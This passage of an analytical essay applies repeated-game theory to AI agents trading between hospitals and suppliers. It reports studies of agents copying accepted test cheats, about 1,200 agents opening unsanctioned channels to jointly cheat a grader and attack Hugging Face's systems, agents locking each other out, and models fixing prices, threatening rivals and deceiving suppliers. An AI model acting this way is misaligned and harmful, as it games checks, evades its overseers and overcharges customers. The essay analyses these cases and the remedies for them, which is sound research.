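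The word "accepted" accounted for part of the effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Without an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The studies used different set-ups, so either the version or the set-up could explain the difference. A hospital that knows only which company made its partner's agent therefore can't rely on either result to predict how that agent will behave.

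An agent's behavior also depends on the prompt and software around the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then ran the same kind of test and found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual prompt and software.

A trading partner sees an agent's moves but not the records and prompts the agent has read. It would therefore not help the partner to define types by how agents respond to what they read, for example by calling gpt-5.6-luna the type that cheats after seeing an accepted cheat.

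An agent can learn only so much about a partner whose type can change. In the earlier example, three sound deliveries made the hospital's agent 96% sure that it faced a reciprocator, and if types were fixed, more sound deliveries would bring it arbitrarily close to certainty. But if there is a 5% chance each week that an update turns a reciprocator into an opportunist, or the reverse, the agent can never be more than about 93% sure that next Monday's partner will be a reciprocator, no matter how many sound deliveries it has received in a row.

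Strategies that only respond to the partner's moves hold up better. Suppose the swaps have a 90% chance of continuing each week, and the partner plays grim trigger but has a 5% chance each week of turning into a permanent defector. Cooperating until the partner defects is worth 22.8 points, and defecting from the start is worth 13.8. Cooperating remains better until the weekly chance of the partner turning passes about 32%.

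The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues is more fragile, because it treats a single defection as permanent proof of selfishness. If a hospital says it has since replaced its agent's prompt, its partner has some reason to try again, although a hospital that cheats on purpose can make the same claim.

### The session ends before the relationship does

Some changes in behaviour disappear with the session that produced them. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly closed, to 39% against 32%.

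Forgetting was useful there, but an offence can be punished only if someone remembers it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes agents as entering a market with "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them".

If a hospital starts a new session for every Monday's swap, each session has a horizon of one round, though the hospital may expect hundreds of rounds. An agent that maximizes only its own session's payoff should defect. If the agents instead maximize their hospitals' long-run totals, and both hospitals keep logs that their agents read, the agents are playing the repeated game. Grim trigger then still needs a δ of at least 0.5, where δ is the chance that the hospitals keep trading, regardless of how long each agent's session lasts.

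Cooperation can still be the better choice when the logs are imperfect. Suppose the chance of another swap, δ, is 0.9, and the partner's agents play tit-for-tat but sometimes start a session without learning what happened last time. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is better if there is at least a 2/3 chance that the next swap happens and the partner remembers this one, so the partner has to remember at least 74% of the time.

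Economists have studied the same problem in firms, which outlive their employees. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite careers cooperate more inside an organisation that has no end. How the organisation replaces them can matter. Suppose each hospital's agent serves for exactly two weeks, and the hospitals replace their agents in alternate weeks, so that a new agent always meets one in its final week. By custom, new agents cooperate and departing agents defect, and if a new agent breaks the custom, everyone defects from then on. A new agent that follows the custom gets 0 points in its first week and 5 in its second, while one that defects in its first week gets 1 point in each.

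The agents therefore average 2.5 points a week, even though each knows exactly when it will leave. If the hospitals replaced both agents at once, backward induction would reduce their average to 1 point a week. With longer careers, the agents can average more than 2.5 points. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such players can approximately reach any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough.

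People do not follow this theory closely. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared organisations that replaced their two members one at a time with organisations that replaced both together. It found at best weak support for the idea that staggered replacement helps cooperation. Newcomers responded to the organisation's history, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

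The custom also relies on each new agent learning how its partner behaved the week before. Lagunoff and Matsui (2004) study organisations in which newcomers know only what their predecessors tell them about the past. They note that the folk theorem fails for many games when players have no memory of what happened before they arrived. A predecessor may also have a reason to lie, so a hospital would do better to keep its own delivery log than to rely on its agents' notes.

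If agents meet a different partner every week, other agents have to remember how each one behaved. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models a large population whose members leave at random and are replaced by newcomers. Each member carries a count of its own recorded defections, some of which are mistakes. Two partners cooperate if both their counts are below a set limit, and otherwise defect.

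That system cannot reliably support cooperation under the hospitals' payoffs. Defecting gains an agent 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and it adds the same mark to the agent's record either way. If a clean record is worth giving up 2 points for, it is also worth giving up 1, so the agent will cooperate even with known cheats, who then go unpunished. A record that showed whether each defection was against a cheat could avoid this, but it would also need information about the past of the partner and of the partner's partners.

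Designers can also build AI agents that punish cheats even when doing so lowers the agent's own score. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) points out that the agents' design determines who bears the burden of punishing cheats.

With erasable records, a longer horizon can reduce cooperation, the reverse of its usual effect. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models players who can delete the entry for any round, so a player's record never has to get worse. Once a player has the best record available, it gains nothing by cooperating again. If players live long enough, nearly all of them reach that point, and they almost always defect. With payoffs like the hospitals', some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans if the players are patient enough. Newcomers then cooperate to earn a first good mark, while established players defect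 against everyone.

Without any records, even a few unresponsive players can prevent cooperation. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) consider anonymous players matched at random, some of whom may always make the same move. They prove that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is impossible under a technical condition on how many such players there might be. The folk theorem for two lasting partners therefore applies much better to two hospitals with good logs than to an open market of short-lived agents.

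### Copies of a model choose alike

The argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma assumes that the partner's move is fixed, whatever the agent itself does. This is a strange assumption when the partner is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, because the two may tend to make the same choice. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their code branches exactly the same name.

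*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take their similarity to a partner into account. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. Each rate is approximate because it comes from ten answers.

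In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. They seem to have cooperated because they expected it to benefit them. To describe this behavior, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium, in which a player that considers changing its strategy expects its partner to make the same change with probability b. When b is zero, this is the ordinary equilibrium.

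Suppose two hospital agents are cooperating in a one-off swap and one considers defecting. Defecting would earn it 1 point with probability b and 5 points otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4b. Cooperating earns 3 points, so it is at least as good if b is 0.5 or more. To rule out occasional defection as well, b must be at least 2/3.

Whether an agent should cooperate because its copy will choose the same way is controversial. The agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, but doesn't cause it. Two copies that both reject this reasoning also choose alike, and both defect. A similarity score also doesn't prove that two agents are similar. Some models responded to the score even when Kundu and colleagues based it on random noise, so a partner could exploit these models by making up a score.

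Similarity between agents can undermine cooperation in a repeated game. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. Anthropic describes this in one sentence, so it isn't clear whether the agents defected because they knew which round was last.

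A shared end date could easily produce that result. Suppose two copies plan to defect only in the last of ten rounds, as GPT-5 and its copy did, for 28 points each. Each copy works out that it could get 30 by also defecting in the ninth round, so both do and get 26 each. Two different agents would be less likely to choose the same round. If only one of them defected in the ninth round, it would get 30 points and its partner 25, which is 3 points more in total than the two copies get.

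The copies lose points because they act alike but each plans as if the other will act differently. An agent that expected its copy to match every move would cooperate to the end and get 30 points. The models in the one-off experiment received a number that drew their attention to the similarity, but in a long game, an agent looking for the best moment to defect may not consider that its copy will do the same.

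If a hundred hospital-supplier pairs use the same model and their contracts all expire on 31 December, every agent may start sending bad stock in the same week, when no hospital can find a better supplier. Anthropic saw a comparable failure when agents shared a system for running jobs. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Both hospitals' agents could also leave at the same time because they run on the same AI model and its maker withdraws it. Cooperation is hardest in Salmi's model when agents leave together. Staggering the agents' contracts and replacements would help for the same reason that staggered careers do in theory.

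Copies can also fail together when there is no end date. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when something in the environment leads one instance of a model to misbehave, others are likely to follow, either because they imitate it or because they meet the same trigger. Ten honest copies are therefore much weaker evidence of how an eleventh will behave in a new situation than ten honest independent agents would be.

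Grim trigger and tit-for-tat remain equilibria between copies because both players already follow the same strategy in them. Predictions that depend on one player outguessing the other are less reliable.

### The agents may misunderstand the game

Players in Harsanyi's theory know that there is another player, though they may be unsure of each other's payoffs, but real agents may not know whether there is another player.

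The three copies in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment were in that position at first. Each had to use a different language, and they had four hours. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. When the agents found their work undone, they quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs and, in many runs, locked each other out of the system.

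All three agents were following legitimate instructions. Their moves looked hostile only because each agent assumed the others knew about its task. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion if the explanations it considers don't include a conflicting assignment.

Some models recovered. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not end at all. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments.

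In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, so the truces did not come from gentler behaviour at the start. The stronger models could do more damage sooner, but they were also better at working out what the others wanted. Because all three agents were copies of one model, the experiment doesn't show whether agents from different companies would make peace as easily.

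Even much smaller misunderstandings can end cooperation. Suppose one hospital counts gloves as sound if they have not expired when they leave, and the other only if they have a month left. Both agents believe they are cooperating. If they disagree about 5% of deliveries, two grim-trigger agents have only a 36% chance of completing ten swaps of two deliveries each without a dispute that starts permanent defection.

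The folk theorem still describes what two agents could agree on once they know the real payoffs. Until then, the required δ is calculated from payoffs that may be wrong. An agent that asks about a disputed box before punishing its partner loses little if the partner is cheating, and may save the relationship if it isn't.

### Some agents give up their own success

Backward induction predicts that agents become less cooperative as their end approaches, but in the Hugging Face incident many became more cooperative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Each agent had its own cybersecurity task, but they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic grader, and about 700 joined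 the attack.

Some of the agents' experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its own task. Recruiter agents looked for volunteers, often among those with little of their budget left. METR saw a number of cases in which volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information. Agents near the end of their runs also passed on what they had learned. One gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget.

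Many volunteers sacrificed little, because they had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have and believed that the grader would reject their work for it. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of success needs to care only slightly about a hundred others to give up that chance for them. But an agent that cared only about its own result would have had no reason to help.

In the clearest case, an agent that still had a very large budget doubted that it should end its run early, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and then apparently decided to keep its word. But an agent that had invented a method of gathering information about the grader did not give in. It deleted its own version minutes before finishing because the risk to its task outweighed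 the likely benefit.

These cases do not show that the whole group was altruistic. METR had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 said they wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the group or reciprocity. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, although they could have.

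i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because their training made them agreeable. They may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing. Or their training may have rewarded success as a group. There is some evidence for the third. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes that this taught them to collaborate through unofficial channels as well. The explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet separated them experimentally.

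Game theory can model agents that care about others if the payoffs reflect their real preferences. Suppose a hospital's agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of its own. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w. If w is at least 2/3, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does, so the number of rounds left no longer matters.

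A selfish partner can still exploit such an agent, and a hospital that uses the agent would bear the loss without having agreed to it. The hospital would need to know its own agent's type as well as the partner's.

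## When does cooperation between agents harm other people?

An overly generous agent harms its own owner, who at least chose to use it. Cooperation can also harm people who have no agent in the game. In a price cartel, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

### A cartel is a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two suppliers sell identical gloves to a hospital that needs 100 boxes a week. The hospital buys from the cheaper supplier and splits its order if the prices are equal. Each box costs a supplier $10, and each supplier's pricing agent can charge $16 or $14. These are the weekly profits, with the agent's own first.

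| | Rival charges $16 | Rival charges $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges $16 | $300, $300 | $0, $400 |
| Agent charges $14 | $400, $0 | $200, $200 |

Each supplier earns more by charging $14, whatever its rival charges, but both earn more if they both charge $16 than if they both charge $14. Charging $16 is therefore the cooperative move, and grim trigger can sustain it if δ is at least 0.5, as in the hospitals' swaps.

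The hospital pays $1,600 a week instead of $1,400, so the suppliers' gain comes entirely from its budget. If it also buys less, it loses more than they gain. Suppose it buys only 90 boxes at $16 and gives up ten that it valued at $15 each on average. The hospital is then $190 a week worse off, while the suppliers are only $140 better off.

The same conditions that help two hospitals trade honestly also help two suppliers overcharge them. A longer relationship raises δ, and quick detection of price cuts makes punishment a stronger threat. If the suppliers' programs can read each other's code, they may not need repeated dealings at all. A program that charges $16 if its rival runs an exact copy, and $14 otherwise, is a version of CliqueBot that sets prices, and it can sustain the $16 price even if the suppliers compete for only a single week.

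Larger cartels are harder to sustain, because a supplier that undercuts the others takes all their customers. With the same prices and costs, the required δ rises to 0.75 for three suppliers and about 0.93 for eight.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be seen as a pricing game with two prices. They had simple trial-and-error learning algorithms play it. The algorithms cooperated only where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and they cooperated more when its payoff was higher or when future payoffs had more weight. These factors had little effect on ChatGPT's behavior.

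### What pricing agents do

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

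Anthropic counts the matching as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices when they compete hard, though those prices are close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels, so its experiment is better evidence that agents will agree to fix prices than that they can fix them without talking.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds and could not talk to each other. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write down plans to read in the next round. The prompts asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion or say that the rival was an AI. Each unit cost 1. At that cost, firms competing in a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist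 that owned both would charge 1.92.

The researchers tested two prompts in 21 runs each. One told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged about 1.69 with the undercutting reminder and were substantially higher with the profitability instruction, which brought total profits close to a monopolist's.

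In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the effect remained despite two years of progress in language models. The average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive price and about 70% of the way to the monopoly price.

The agents' plans to avoid price wars partly caused the high prices. Fish and colleagues reset the original runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they substituted plans to undercut the competitor, the agent lowered its price by about the same amount.

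Yet the punishment the agents feared was mild. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first prompt tended to cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round. When agents with different prompts met, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. Some agents with the first prompt even charged more than a monopolist would, which lowers the sellers' combined profit. Part of the overcharging may therefore be excessive caution rather than a strategy that could survive a determined competitor, though customers pay too much in either case.

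Changing the agents' horizon barely lowered prices. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the second prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should make rational sellers less willing to protect a cartel. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

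Other experiments suggest that collusion without communication depends heavily on the set-up. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Gemini agents in two repeated games where restraint benefits all the players. When the prompt asked only for the highest total payoff over all rounds, the agents changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on how they started. When the prompt explained the benefits of restraint and told them to punish exploitation, they came close to the best joint outcome in one of the games. These results are much weaker evidence of spontaneous collusion than those of Fish and colleagues.

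Buyers can also collude. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour when language models bid against each other in auctions, where low bids harm the seller. If two hospitals' purchasing agents learned to trust each other, they could together hold down the price they pay a small supplier.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Agents based on different models operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and they can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. Later Claude models also formed price-fixing cartels in the simulation.

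According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the lies, illegal cartels and threats then disappeared.

That claim goes too far for the cartels, which the system card does not mention. Its discussion concerns Vending-Bench 2, in which each model runs a business without rival models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer showed the deception and power-seeking of its predecessors but still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, it joined a price-fixing agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened other sellers with a price war if they broke the agreed price. In one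 message, the model warned a rival that the model and another seller had much larger reserves.

The change in training also seems to have made the model easier to exploit. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had. At the maximum reasoning setting, its average final balance in Vending-Bench 2 was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The gap was smaller at a lower reasoning setting, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning also made the model lose track of earlier events. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misconduct.

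Results with later models are mixed. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

A July 2026 test showed that these cartels can be fragile. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the competing models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. If the three machines had been sharing customers equally and all the customers then switched to the cheapest, Sol's profit would have nearly tripled until the others responded. Vending Times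 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, Sol two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 one. Customers benefit when cartel members undercut one another, but after a one-cent cut they still pay almost the full cartel price.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported no collusion by any of the three models, although all three deceived their suppliers. A developer's name is therefore a poor way to predict whether its next model will join a cartel.

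These simulations may also be a poor guide to real markets. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes justified their conduct by noting that they were in a simulation. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty rather than on ethical grounds. Such a model might behave well only where it expects enforcement.

### Would the remedies also stop useful cooperation?

Rivals that cannot see each other's prices quickly are slower to punish a price cut. If the two glove suppliers learned each other's prices only after four weeks, an agent that undercut would earn $400 a week for four weeks before the punishment started, and the δ required to sustain high prices would rise from 0.5 to about 0.84. A four-week delay in discovering bad stock would raise the hospitals' threshold by the same amount.

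However, a hospital needs to know what it received, while a supplier in a cartel needs to know what its rival charged someone else. A regulator could therefore restrict information about rivals' prices without restricting the information hospitals need. In November 2025, the US Justice Department took this approach in a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would allow training on such data only once it is at least a year old.

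Hiding prices has limits, because a supplier that suddenly loses all its orders can guess why. Buyers also need public prices to compare sellers, and a general ban on sharing information about third parties would remove the records that help strangers trust each other. Still, Yao and colleagues offer some support for hiding individual moves. They found that agents that saw only the total of everyone's choices acted erratically and failed to cooperate, even though they could work out their own payoffs from that total.

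Using different models in a market does not prevent cartels by itself, although agents that think alike may settle on the same high price more easily. The agents that accepted Sol's price floor came from different developers, and Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two firms gave GPT-4 different prompts. A seller that refuses to collude, as GPT-5.5 did, helps a market more than several different models that are all willing to collude. Variety also protects useful systems from failing all at once, but requiring it would rule out cooperation that depends on two agents recognising that they are copies.

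**Limits on communication.** Closing private channels would prevent the explicit agreements that Anthropic saw and make it harder to threaten a rival by email. It would not have changed the results of Fish and colleagues, whose agents had no such channels. A complete ban on communication would also do great harm, because agents need to talk to settle a disputed delivery or discover that their instructions conflict. A narrower rule could forbid competing sellers' agents from discussing prices and require their owners to keep records of their other messages. Those records would help investigators, unless the agents learned to hide agreements in innocent-looking text.

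An auditor can test an agent for collusion by putting it in a simulated market with the prompt its owner actually uses, having a rival cut its price, and seeing what the agent does. This is a better test than asking the agent whether it colludes. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it said it would not help form a cartel. The test leaves useful cooperation alone if the auditor also checks who is harmed. Two hospitals that punish each other for bad stock may look much like two suppliers that punish price cuts, but only the suppliers' customers pay more.

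An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, so auditors also need records from real trading. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends human review of price changes above a set threshold. That would probably have caught Opus 4.8's 34% increase, but not a price that stays high because nobody cuts it. Using audit results in training also carries a risk. Anderson warns that if misconduct still earns high rewards, adding an AI grader to watch for it may teach models to collude more subtly.

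**Liability for owners.** In the glove example, the cartel earns each supplier an extra $100 a week. If the authorities have a 2% chance of catching it in any week, a fine of $5,000 per supplier cancels the expected gain. If the chance is only 0.2%, because the agents leave no messages, the fine must be $50,000. Competition authorities can also offer leniency to the first member that confesses, which gives each supplier another way to profit from betraying the other.

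Proving fault is harder. Fish and colleagues note that several merchants could each use a language model in good faith and still overcharge their customers. They quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a pricing algorithm shared by competitors as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It would not clearly cover two firms whose separate agents reach high prices without an agreement.

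Holding owners liable whatever they intended would close that gap and give them a reason to test their agents. But if courts treated matching prices as sufficient proof of collusion, they would also punish honest competitors with similar costs. A hospital might stop its agent from swapping surplus gloves with a neighbouring hospital, for fear that a court would mistake this for a cartel.
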